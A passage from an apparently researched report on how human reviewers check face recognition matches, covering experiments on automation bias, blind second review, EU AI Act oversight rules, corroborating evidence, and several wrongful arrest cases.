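An explanation could give the reviewer something to look for in the photographs, which a score alone does not. In face recognition, the explanation is often a heat map that colours the parts of the face according to their effect on the similarity score. Doh, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) produce such maps in *Found in Translation* by covering one part of a face at a time and recalculating the score. If the score falls sharply when the nose is covered, the nose was contributing to the match. For one pair with a score of 0.94, their map marked the eyes as dissimilar and the rest of the face as similar.

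Engineers usually test whether a map describes the algorithm faithfully. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) uses two common measures. Deletion removes the regions the map ranks as most important and records how quickly the score drops. Insertion adds them back and records how quickly the score recovers. A map can pass both tests and still be useless to a reviewer, because it shows what produced the machine's answer without showing whether that answer is right. Maps can also be slow to compute. One method compared in the paper had to run its network 2,260 times to make a single map.

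When the machine matches two strangers because their eyes are similar, an accurate map will highlight the eyes. The reviewer sees a real resemblance there and may never check the ears. A map of the features that differ would be more likely to help her, because it would direct her to evidence against the match. On a blurred face, though, the region it marks as different might contain only a shadow.

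Kokje and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there had been a lack of studies on how people use such explanations in face recognition. They cite a 2022 experiment by Boyd and colleagues in which people examining computer-generated faces did better with the AI's verdict but gained nothing from heat maps. They also describe Papenkordt's 2024 study of object classification, where people could ask for a written explanation and a number showing how certain the AI was. Asking made people reject good advice less often, but they accepted bad advice as often as before.

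The meal experiment suggests that people easily overlook an explanation that exposes a mistake. The AI gave a suggestion and listed the ingredients it had recognised. Its mistakes came from missing the ingredient richest in carbohydrates, so participants could have caught them by noticing, for example, that the rice on the plate wasn't on the list. But when people saw the list and suggestion immediately, they named the right ingredient for only 8 per cent of the meals the AI got wrong. Every version with AI advice included the list, so the experiment can't show whether the list helped or hurt.

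Buçinca and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was low. This made no clear difference compared with showing the explanation alone. Such a warning can work only if the system's confidence is low when it is wrong, but a face recognition system may report high confidence when it wrongly matches a close look-alike.

Researchers could test a heat map by giving some reviewers the correct map and others one from a different pair of images. If both groups became equally confident, the reviewers would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The test should include the machine's real errors on poor images, because reviewers have little need for an explanation when a pair is easy.

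### The safeguards compared

In most rows of the table, the baseline is showing the machine's verdict immediately. The exceptions are the meal experiment, where the baseline is an immediate suggestion with an explanation, and the rows on stated accuracy, where the baseline is given in the row. A blank means the study reported no result of that kind.

| Change and study | When the machine is right | When the machine is wrong | Overall accuracy | Time |
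|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on request (Kokje and colleagues, 80 people) | Slightly more errors | Fewer errors, possibly by chance | No clear difference | |
| Verdict only after disagreement (Kokje and colleagues, 86 people) | Fewer errors | More errors, counting mistakes made before any advice | No clear difference | |
| Provisional diagnosis first (Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists) | Less agreement with the AI | Less agreement with the AI | Marginally lower | No longer |
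| Decide first, ask or wait (Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people across all conditions) | Probably more errors, by calculation | Fewer errors | No clear difference | |
| Score in place of verdict (Mueller and colleagues, 110 people) | Less leaning towards "same" | | No clear difference | About 22 minutes a session with either |
| Score added to verdict (Kokje and colleagues, 75 people) | Fewer errors | No clear difference | 1.1 points higher | |
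| Stated accuracy against none (Kokje and colleagues, 94 people) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | |
| Stated accuracy of 65% against 95%, random labels (Barragan and colleagues, 334 people) | 71% correct against 73% | About 65% correct in both | No clear difference | |
| Heat map (Boyd and colleagues, computer-generated faces) | | | No improvement | |
| Confidence message added to explanation (Buçinca and colleagues) | | No clear difference | No clear difference | |

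## Second reviewers, workload, selection and training

No way of displaying the machine's answer made reviewers reliable at catching its mistakes. An agency can also add a second reviewer, allow more time for each pair, or choose and train its reviewers better.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose a reviewer accepts 30 per cent of the wrong matches she sees. If a second reviewer is just as fallible, but her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, only 9 per cent of the wrong matches (0.30 × 0.30) get past both. This requires a blind second review, in which she does not know the first reviewer's answer. If she sees that answer and endorses 80 per cent of everything the first reviewer accepted, 24 per cent of the wrong matches (0.30 × 0.80) get through.

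A second reviewer also rejects some of the correct candidates. The table shows the outcomes for 100 correct and 100 incorrect candidates, assuming that each reviewer working alone would accept 80 of the correct ones.

| Arrangement | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Share of acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 30 | 27% |
| Second reviewer sees the first answer and endorses 80% of acceptances | 64 | 24 | 27% |
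| Two blind reviewers, both must accept | 64 | 9 | 12% |
| Two blind reviewers, a third blind reviewer settles disagreements | 90 | 22 | 19% |

The reviewer who endorses 80 per cent of what she sees rejects the same proportion of right and wrong candidates. The agency loses 16 true matches, and the matches it keeps are no more likely to be correct than before. In practice she would probably reject wrong matches somewhat more often than right ones, so this row is a little pessimistic. Two blind reviewers also lose 16 true matches, but they cut the wrong ones from 30 to 9. Asking a third reviewer to settle disagreements recovers the true matches but lets through 13 more wrong ones, so it is better suited to finding leads than to deciding whether to arrest someone.

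Even blind reviewers can make related mistakes, because they look at the same pictures. Suppose half of the wrong matches are easy to reject and the other half are close look-alikes. If each reviewer accepts 10 per cent of the easy pairs and 50 per cent of the look-alikes, each accepts 30 per cent overall. Both reviewers would accept 1 per cent of the easy pairs and 25 per cent of the look-alikes, or 13 per cent of all wrong matches, rather than the 9 per cent expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

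Fingerprint examiners also repeat each other's errors more often than they would by chance. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), examiners wrongly excluded 8.8 per cent of matching pairs. If their errors were unrelated, a second examiner would repeat about 9 per cent of those errors. The researchers estimated that a second examiner working independently would repeat 19 per cent and contradict the rest. When examiners judged the same prints again months later, they repeated about 30 per cent of their own errors, so a colleague was a better check than the same person looking again. All of these errors were missed matches, and the figures for false matches could be different.

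If an agency sends on only accepted matches, the second reviewer can work out the first reviewer's answer even if it is hidden. Mixing in pairs that the first reviewer rejected would prevent this. Both reviewers should also record an answer before they see the AI's result, because a wrong "same person" would push them towards the same mistake.

### Blind and non-blind verification

There is little evidence on how knowing the first examiner's conclusion affects a second examiner. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, found only one study of verification in firearms work, where examiners decide whether a particular gun fired a bullet. In that study, the odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when she did not know the first conclusion. If examiners who knew it disagreed in 2 per cent of cases, those who did not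 would disagree in about 9 per cent. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second.

The study found that knowing a colleague's conclusion made people more likely to agree with it. Because it used real European casework, in which nobody knew the right answers, it could not show whether the extra disagreements under blind review corrected mistakes or introduced new ones.

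Scurich and Albright also describe a 2023 proficiency test in which 22 per cent of firearms examiners matched at least one bullet to a gun that had not fired it. One of these examiners reported that a colleague who knew his conclusions had verified them and agreed without further discussion. Scurich and Albright argue that laboratories should abandon such checks, which they consider worse than ineffective because the checks give the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. One failed check doesn't show how often these checks fail. But even if non-blind reviewers catch some errors, the concern about false independence still holds, because a court that hears of two examiners will probably assume that they judged the evidence separately.

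For faces, the closest evidence is that labels presented as human influenced Howard and colleagues' volunteers. Those volunteers had no working relationship with the supposed labeller, and a junior reviewer may find it harder to contradict her supervisor than they did to disagree with a stranger.

Blind review is practical, at least on a small scale. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes the procedure in the firearms section of Houston's forensic laboratory. Normally the second examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusions. In a blind verification the laboratory masks both, and the section manager records the two conclusions before the examiners discuss them, which preserves a record of disagreements they might otherwise settle in conversation. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, the section introduced the procedure in November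 2015 for one case a month. Checking so few cases can help the laboratory monitor its work, but it protects very few suspects.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require a second person for some face searches. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, with its 2026 amendments. Under this article, companies must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, override its output, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the article calls automation bias. Reviewers who are aware of this tendency can still give in to it.

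The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for the name of someone filmed in a public place. An organisation may not act on the system's identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt its police, even though their mistakes can put innocent people in jail.

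These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new date for the category that includes remote biometric identification is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The article does not expressly require the second person to work without seeing the first person's answer. "Separately" could mean that two people examine the images independently, or only that each confirms the result. Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports the weaker reading. It allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, says the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and suggests that automatically logging each verification in the system could be enough. Such a log would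 look the same whether the second person had compared the faces or copied the first person's answer.

The stronger reading can reasonably be defended, because Article 14 gives the prevention of harm as the purpose of oversight, and a second person who mostly repeats the first answer prevents little harm. But an agency could probably defend a non-blind procedure by relying on the wording and the recital. If it wants the calculated protection, it will have to require blinding in its own rules.

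### Less time to look

A second review roughly doubles the work, so an agency with a fixed staff may have to give reviewers less time for each review. Hua and colleagues tested how time pressure affects the use of a machine's advice. Their 129 online participants in the United States judged 78 pairs of faces, half of them matching. Each person saw a third of the pairs for two seconds, a third for five and a third for ten. After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated system's verdict, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. They knew that the system was right on 92.3 per cent of pairs. The first-answer figures in the table are calculated from the published averages.

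| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The machine helped most when people had the least time, roughly halving the accuracy gap between the two-second and ten-second conditions. People also changed their answers more often under time pressure. Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the machine, but note that hurried people made more mistakes at first and so disagreed more often with an accurate machine. The number of changed answers was about 48 per cent of the number of wrong first answers at two seconds and 46 per cent at ten. Hurried people may therefore have changed more answers because they made more mistakes, rather than because they were more willing to defer to the machine.

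When the machine was wrong, its advice reduced the number of right answers by 44 per cent with a viewing time of two seconds, 45 per cent with five and 31 per cent with ten. The differences between these reductions could be due to chance, because the machine made only two mistakes in each condition. The experiment therefore does not show that hurried reviewers catch as many errors as unhurried ones.

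Participants deferred to the machine more often when they were less sure of their own answers. Those who had only guessed switched to the machine's answer on 30 per cent of pairs when it was right and 33 per cent when it was wrong. Those who had answered "definitely" switched on about 7 per cent in both cases. These percentages include pairs on which participants already agreed with the machine, so they don't measure how well people distinguished good advice from bad. But they suggest that anything that makes reviewers less certain, including a poor image, could make them switch more often.

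The experiment only loosely resembles a busy checkpoint. Reported target times at passport control are 40 to 70 seconds per traveller. The experiment's ten-second limit was hardly a restriction, because people without a time limit usually decide about a pair of faces in five or six seconds. Real reviewers can also look at the faces again after seeing the verdict. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed a similar pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

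The first answers are the most useful result for an agency deciding how to divide its staff's time. Cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to five reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. If that holds for real work, two blind reviewers with half the time each should catch more wrong matches than one reviewer with all of it. This may not hold for a careful comparison of two blurred faces, which can take much longer than ten seconds.

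Long shifts are also a problem because accuracy at face matching falls as people continue with the task. According to the title of a 2015 paper by Alenezi and colleagues, "enforced rest and desk-switching cannot maintain identification accuracy".

### When wrong matches are rare

A reviewer who checks an accurate machine may see hundreds of right answers for every wrong one. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed bags, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Mueller and colleagues review this research in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, and add that people miss rare targets more often as time passes.

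In face matching, part of the explanation is a change in the criterion, the amount of evidence a reviewer demands before saying "same person". The bell-curve model gives the criterion that produces the fewest errors overall:

ideal c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln(share of different-person pairs ÷ share of same-person pairs)

The next table applies it to a reviewer whose sensitivity stays at 1.5.

| Different-person pairs in the queue | Ideal criterion | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | Overall accuracy |
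|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| 10% | −1.46 | 99% | 76% | 91% |
| 1% | −3.06 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 99% |

When one pair in every hundred is an impostor, this reviewer is most accurate if she accepts almost everyone, including 99 per cent of the impostors, even though her ability to tell faces apart has not changed. Rewarding overall accuracy would encourage this, so an agency has to count a false match as worse than a missed one. To do this in the formula, it multiplies the share of different-person pairs by how many times worse a false match is. If a false match is nine times as bad, the ideal criterion for the queue with 10 per cent impostors returns to 0, and she accepts 23 per cent of the impostors.

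Real people seem to shift in the same direction. In one experiment in *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, participants made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, whether mismatches or matches made up 20 per cent of the pairs. Growns and Kukucka found the same with fingerprints, according to *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*. People missed more matches when matches were rare and made more false matches when matches were common.

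Experiments disagree on whether people get worse at spotting impostors when impostors are rare. Papesh and Goldinger found that they do, but Kokje and colleagues cite two studies that found no significant difference. In several of the experiments, however, people became more inclined to say "same" when most pairs matched. Mueller and colleagues cite a study that found the effect in professional groups too.

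If the machine and the first reviewer have both removed wrong matches, the second reviewer sees even fewer of them and has more reason to expect each pair to be a true match. Mixing in pairs that the first reviewer rejected would not only conceal the first reviewer's answers but also counter this expectation, by making different-person pairs more common. Planted test cases with known answers would also help.

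### Choosing reviewers

An agency could look for people who work well with a machine. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 Americans judged 40 pairs of faces on their own and another 40 with the verdicts of a simulated system that was right on 95 per cent of them. Their average accuracy was 82.2 per cent without the system and 91.3 per cent with it. The 130 people who had said beforehand that they trusted the system typically gained 10 percentage points, while the 30 who did not trust it gained about 6. Fifteen people got all 40 assisted pairs right.

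The system was right on 38 of the 40 pairs, so most of the possible gain came from accepting its advice. Eight people copied every answer and so scored 95 per cent. On the two pairs that the system got wrong, people who trusted it averaged 1.06 right answers, compared with 1.33 for those who did not. Both groups had averaged about 1.55 out of two on similar pairs without advice. Trust therefore seems to have helped people when the advice was right but hurt them when it was wrong. If the system made more mistakes, as it might on blurred images, the trusting reviewers could lose their advantage.

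The 15 people with perfect scores corrected both of the machine's errors, but only one of those errors was a false match. On average, participants were right on about 56 per cent of the pairs that the machine got wrong. If all 160 participants had that chance on each of the two pairs, about 49 would have corrected both without any special skill. Most of those 49 would still have missed a perfect score by overruling the machine when it was right. Eight people corrected both errors but overturned two right answers, so they scored 95 per cent, the same as those who had copied every answer. Carragher and colleagues would have to test the 15 on many more wrong verdicts to find out whether they had a real skill.

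Attitudes to machines may also be a poor basis for selecting reviewers. In one of Mueller and colleagues' experiments, scores on a ten-question measure of trust in AI were unrelated to how much 56 Londoners improved with a system's help. The questions differed between the two studies, and the strongest results in Carragher and colleagues' study came from comparing people's trust in the system with their confidence in themselves.

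Ability is a better guide, if the agency measures it. In the American study, people's confidence in their own face matching had almost no relation to their accuracy. Those who equalled or beat the system had averaged 85.7 per cent without its help, compared with 79.2 per cent for the rest. Mueller and colleagues also found that people who did better alone made better use of the machine's advice.

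Job titles are less informative about face-matching skill. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better than untrained people. Specialist facial examiners and super-recognisers do reliably better, and could make a second review much stronger. If two blind reviewers each accepted 15 per cent of wrong matches instead of 30, and their errors were unrelated, about 2 per cent would get past both instead of 9.

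It is less certain that exceptional people resist a wrong answer from the machine. A better memory for faces gave no protection in the corridor-video experiment, though only one participant was a super-recogniser. Wrong advice also misled the professionals in Ng's experiment. An agency's selection test should therefore include some wrong machine verdicts and images as poor as those the agency reviews.

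### Training and warnings

Selection matters partly because face-matching ability seems hard to teach. Carragher and colleagues cite two papers by Towler and colleagues in support of this, and a third by the same group that suggests the opposite. In a study of German passport officers, the officers did better than novices, which suggests that their initial training may have helped, but those who had worked longest did worst. The officers weren't randomly assigned to the job, so the difference could also come from who applied and who stayed.

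Training can also aim to teach reviewers that machines make mistakes. Carragher and colleagues told participants the system's accuracy and showed them an example, labelled as an error, of it matching two different people. Participants still did worse on pairs with wrong verdicts than on similar pairs without advice. The students at the University of Kent also knew that some labels were wrong, but the labels still influenced them. The warnings did not remove the machine's influence in either experiment. They may have reduced it, but neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison.

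AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, suggests a "forced error mode" in its non-binding guide to Article 14, in which the system deliberately gives wrong output to test whether its users trust it too much. It also recommends training that ends in an assessment. A reviewer who finds out that she accepted a planted false match has evidence about her own work that she could not get from a general warning. To find out whether the lesson lasts, an agency could give planted errors and feedback to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and a written warning to the other half, then test both groups on the same unannounced wrong verdicts some months later.

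## Acting on an accepted match

Even two well-trained reviewers working blind will accept some wrong matches, because a close look-alike can fool both. So police need evidence that doesn't depend on how the person looks before they arrest anyone. Under a policy text from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the degree of suspicion American police need for an arrest. Investigators following such a rule have to know what counts as further evidence.

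### The independence test

Evidence independently corroborates a match if it would still point to the person without the software's suggestion. The detective may look for the evidence only because the software gave him a name, but neither the suggestion nor the resemblance behind it can have helped to produce the evidence. A hotel bill from the town and night of the crime passes this test even if the detective asks for it after the search, because the bill existed before anyone ran the search.

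The evidence must also be improbable if the person is innocent. Suppose a phone record places a suspect in the town where the crime happened. If he lives there and his phone is there on 90 per cent of evenings, the record has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1 and hardly matters. If he lives 300 miles away and visits one evening in a thousand, the ratio could be as high as 1,000.

| Evidence | Would it still point to him without the machine? | Main weakness |
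|---|---|---|
| Travel records | Yes | A missing record proves little, since he could have travelled another way |
| Phone location | Yes | It places the phone, which someone else may have carried |
| Payment data | Yes | The card or account may be stolen |
| The detective's own look at the photographs | No | It relies on the same resemblance |
| A witness line-up | Only in part | The witness has a memory of her own, but the software picked a look-alike |

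Payment data can identify an offender before police have a suspect. In Dillon's case, the man at the restaurant was collecting food ordered in advance, which suggests an online account and a payment. Reason reports that Dillon's lawyers allege, on information and belief, that police never obtained the account or payment records. Investigators could also have sought a warrant for Dillon's phone location.

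A detective who compares the photographs repeats the reviewer's task, usually already knowing the reviewer's conclusion. The comparison can still rule out a suspect, for example one with a tattoo that the offender lacks. But it adds little evidence for a match, because a look-alike whom the software wrongly matched may well fool the detective too.

Independent evidence protects people only if the officer lets it count against the match. In September 2023, a face recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the state's motor vehicle department,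 and arrested him. The officer treated the strongest evidence against the match as part of a crime, as someone already convinced by the machine might do. He later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

### How a search contaminates a line-up

The way police found a suspect affects how likely a witness is to pick him from a line-up if he is innocent. Her choice is therefore not fully independent of the software's match, even though she saw the offender and the software didn't tell her whom to choose.

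1. The search returns people who look like the offender. If he isn't in the database, they are all innocent.
2. A reviewer accepts the most convincing of these look-alikes as the suspect.
3. An officer adds known-innocent fillers who resemble the suspect, so that the suspect won't stand out.
4. The witness compares each face with her memory of the offender. The suspect is there because he looks like the offender, while the fillers are there because they look like the suspect.
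5. She picks the suspect, and the officer records this as a second piece of evidence against him.

Suppose faces differ in ten features, and an innocent suspect shares eight of them with the offender. Each filler shares eight of the ten with the suspect. If the agreements fall at random, a filler shares about 6.4 of the offender's features (0.8 × 8), plus an occasional chance agreement on the two where the suspect and offender differ. The suspect is therefore usually the face on the page most like the offender's, even if the officer does nothing to steer the witness.

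This weakens her choice as evidence. As an invented example, suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time. They pick an innocent one 5 per cent of the time if an anonymous tip led police to him, but 25 per cent if a face search did. The identification then has a likelihood ratio of 12 after a tip and 2.4 after a search. Starting from even odds, it raises the chance that the suspect is guilty to 92 per cent after a tip and 71 per cent after a search.

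The ACLU makes the legal argument about fillers in Dillon's lawsuit, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) calls the array in which the restaurant manager picked him "tainted by a false match". Researchers have tested the mechanism, though without face search software. In 2001 Steven Clark and Jennifer Tunnicliff found that witnesses wrongly chose an innocent look-alike more often when the fillers resembled that person than when they resembled the culprit. Laboratory results cannot show how often real line-ups go wrong this way, because that also depends on how well witnesses remember the offender and what officers tell them.

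Choosing fillers who resemble the probe image would make the line-up fairer but not fully independent, since a suspect who ranked first among millions would probably still resemble the image most closely.

Christopher Gatlin's case began with an assault on a security guard near St. Louis in December 2020. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*, the federal court record describes the probe image as grainy, blurry and taken from above at a distance. A hood and a medical mask hid parts of the face. The search returned several candidates, including Gatlin. Nothing had previously connected him to the crime.

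The guard had suffered a brain injury and repeatedly told police that he could not remember his attackers. Eight months later, police showed him six photographs, and he first leaned towards another man. An officer then encouraged him to consider things such as complexion and clothing, and he eventually chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024, after the defence obtained the body-camera recording of the line-up. The charges ended the following month.

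### Jalil Richardson

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park, and later found it was stolen. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had also run the search in Dillon's case, put footage from the car park through its face recognition system, which returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, with a score of 85 per cent. The buyer then picked Richardson from a photo line-up. But time cards showed that Richardson had been at work nearly 400 miles away, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*.

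Richardson spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. His attorney had been trying to present the work records for months, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

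The Sheriff's Office replied that face recognition was "certainly not the only tool" used to establish probable cause. In its statement, printed in Action News Jax's *JSO: AI ‘not the only tool’*, the office said that after the search, the buyer identified Richardson, as did the buyer's brother, who had been at the sale and saw a line-up separately. It said one judge signed the warrant and another found probable cause after a hearing at which Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again. It also mentioned "other evidence" without describing it.

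This is a fair answer to the charge that police arrested Richardson on a computer match alone. Two people who had met the seller picked out Richardson, which is more evidence than police had in many such cases. But all the evidence in the statement depends on Richardson's resemblance to the seller. If his was the closest face in the line-up, both brothers could have picked him for that reason, so the second identification was weaker evidence than it seemed. By the time of the hearing, the buyer had already studied Richardson's photograph and may have recognised him from that. The judges' decisions added no new evidence that Richardson was the seller.

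Richardson and his wife also say that the other men in the line-up looked nothing like him. If they are right, he would have stood out even without the effect of the search. The work records were the independent evidence, and they counted against the match. A call to his employer before the arrest might have been enough to find them.

In 2025 Sheriff T.K. Waters told Action News Jax that he would probably kick an officer out of his office for bringing him only a face recognition hit as probable cause. In Richardson's case, his officers had more than a face recognition hit and still arrested the wrong man.

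### The photograph on a false identity card

Even a correct photograph match may lead police to someone who had nothing to do with the crime. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent nearly six months in jail after a search linked her to bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. She sued the city and one of its detectives in September 2026 (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

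Police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched with the picture on a fake identity card, and the software returned Lipps's social media photograph. They passed the result to Fargo detectives. The police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, later said the detectives had wrongly assumed that the software had also checked the surveillance pictures of the woman in the banks, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. To connect Lipps with the fraud, police needed to know that the card showed her and that the woman using it was the one pictured. The search could help only with the first, because a fraudster can use someone else's photograph.

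A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). That comparison could have exposed the mistake. Her lawsuit alleges that Lipps and the woman in the video differed in face, build and tattoos. It also alleges that no bank witness had identified Lipps and no record placed her in North Dakota, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

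Police arrested her in July 2025. Part of her time in the Tennessee jail also involved unrelated probation violations, so the match may not account for all of it. After she reached North Dakota, her lawyer produced bank records showing purchases in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. She went free on Christmas Eve.

The two police departments give different accounts of how the search came about. Zibolski said his force had not known West Fargo was using face recognition, while West Fargo said it had received "numerous requests" from Fargo to use its equipment. Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors* adds that the court dismissed the charges but prosecutors can bring them again, and that Zibolski was still unsure whether Lipps had been involved. Zibolski restricted face searches to the criminal investigation division and required training and monthly reports.

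In its answer to the lawsuit, the city acknowledges that it had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training. It denies breaking the law and says investigators used the result alongside other methods (Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*). By 2 December 2026 the city had asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

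### The right photograph and the wrong man

In another Jacksonville case, the software apparently made no mistake. A man on the dating app Skout sent two photographs to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The Sheriff's Office ran the photographs through the software, identified the man they showed and arrested him. But the sender was a known sex offender who had copied the pictures from the arrested man's Facebook page. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that the arrest was based solely on the match.

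The arrested man was a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager with two children. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from them. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, put the cost to him at $45,000.

Even a perfect reviewer would have accepted this match, because both pictures showed the same man. More reviewers, clearer images and hidden scores would not have helped. Neither would a line-up, since the officer had seen only the stolen photographs and would have picked the man in them. Police needed evidence of who controlled the account, such as the internet connection or phone used to access it. The independence test has to cover the whole accusation, including whether the person in the picture committed the act.

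### The Osorio ruling

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the Constitution's protection against unreasonable seizures forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

The case concerned a man who tried to cash a suspect cheque in Florence, Kentucky, in August 2024. A security camera recorded his face clearly. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran the image through face recognition, which linked it to a police mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. According to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account of the ruling in the Argentine legal journal Diario Judicial, the images filed in the case showed two men with different head shapes, hair and features. Both were black and had facial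 hair.

Kilmer told the court issuing the warrant that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools and that the two men matched. He did not mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in January 2025 and held him for about two weeks. Prosecutors dropped the case that May, after he showed he had been working in Nebraska when the man tried to cash the cheque.

Osorio sued, and Kilmer asked Judge Meredith to rule in his favour on the written claims, before either side had gathered evidence. Meredith refused and, for now, also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. He wrote that any reasonable officer would know he needed more than this. He also wrote that trusting the software without question was not very different in principle from trusting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, though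 the software was probably more reliable.

At this stage the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. He has not found that Kilmer broke the law, and Kilmer could still receive immunity based on evidence gathered later. The ruling comes from a trial court, so other courts may consider it but don't have to follow it. It also doesn't stop police from using face searches to find suspects.

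The Osorio ruling also concerns an officer who allegedly had no evidence except the match and concealed where it came from. The case against Richardson included two line-up identifications, so a judge could accept the ruling and still find probable cause against him. The ruling would protect people in his position only if courts also asked whether a line-up was independent of the search.

### Why the count of wrongful arrests is not an error rate

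By June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people arrested in the United States since 2019 because of bad face recognition results, including Dillon and Richardson. Reason reported the figure before the case of the stolen Facebook photographs became public. Even if every entry is right, the count doesn't measure how often searches lead to wrongful arrests.

The count of wrongful arrests alone doesn't give an error rate, which also needs a denominator, such as the number of arrests that followed a search. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5 per cent of 1,000 such arrests but 0.015 per cent of 100,000. The number of searches would be a different denominator, because many searches lead to no arrest.

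The numerator, the number of known cases, is also incomplete. A case usually becomes known because someone has a strong alibi, a lawyer and a reason to speak publicly. An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never appear in the count. Someone whose warrant mentions only "investigative tools" may never learn that police ran an AI search.

Which cases count also depends on the definition. The man whose photographs a stranger used was wrongfully arrested after a correct match. In Reno, Killinger's lawsuit alleges thousands of unlawful arrests based on face recognition, but "unlawful" means that officers lacked probable cause. The casino's system may have identified many of those people correctly.

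Even a single system's error rate can be uncertain. In the Reno case, the casino's security director testified that about 10 per cent of the system's alerts were false, while a former guard put the figure at around 50 per cent (Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*). To settle this disagreement, someone would have to record every alert and check who each person really was.

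### Gun alerts at two schools

When a camera system reports a gun, nobody has time to seek corroborating evidence such as phone records. A human reviewer may be the only check before armed police arrive, and her decision is useful only if it reaches the people acting on the alert.

In October 2025, Omnilert software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student's crisp packet as a possible gun. The principal's letter to families said that the district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. But the principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the student before they found the packet.

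That December, reviewers made the opposite decision about an image from Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Software from ZeroEyes had flagged a clarinet that a student was holding like a rifle. The company's analysts, who check images before an alert goes out, sent the alert, and the school went into lockdown while police responded. ZeroEyes defended the decision, arguing that sending the alert was safer than holding it back.

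The company's argument has some force, because people could die if a reviewer misses a real gun. A reviewer who thinks there is a small chance of a gun may reasonably raise the alarm. But guns are rare, so even careful reviewers will send police to many harmless objects. If a system produces 1,000 false alerts for every real gun and reviewers pass on 2 per cent of them, police will respond to 20 false alarms for each real gun, each time sending armed officers to a child who has done nothing wrong.

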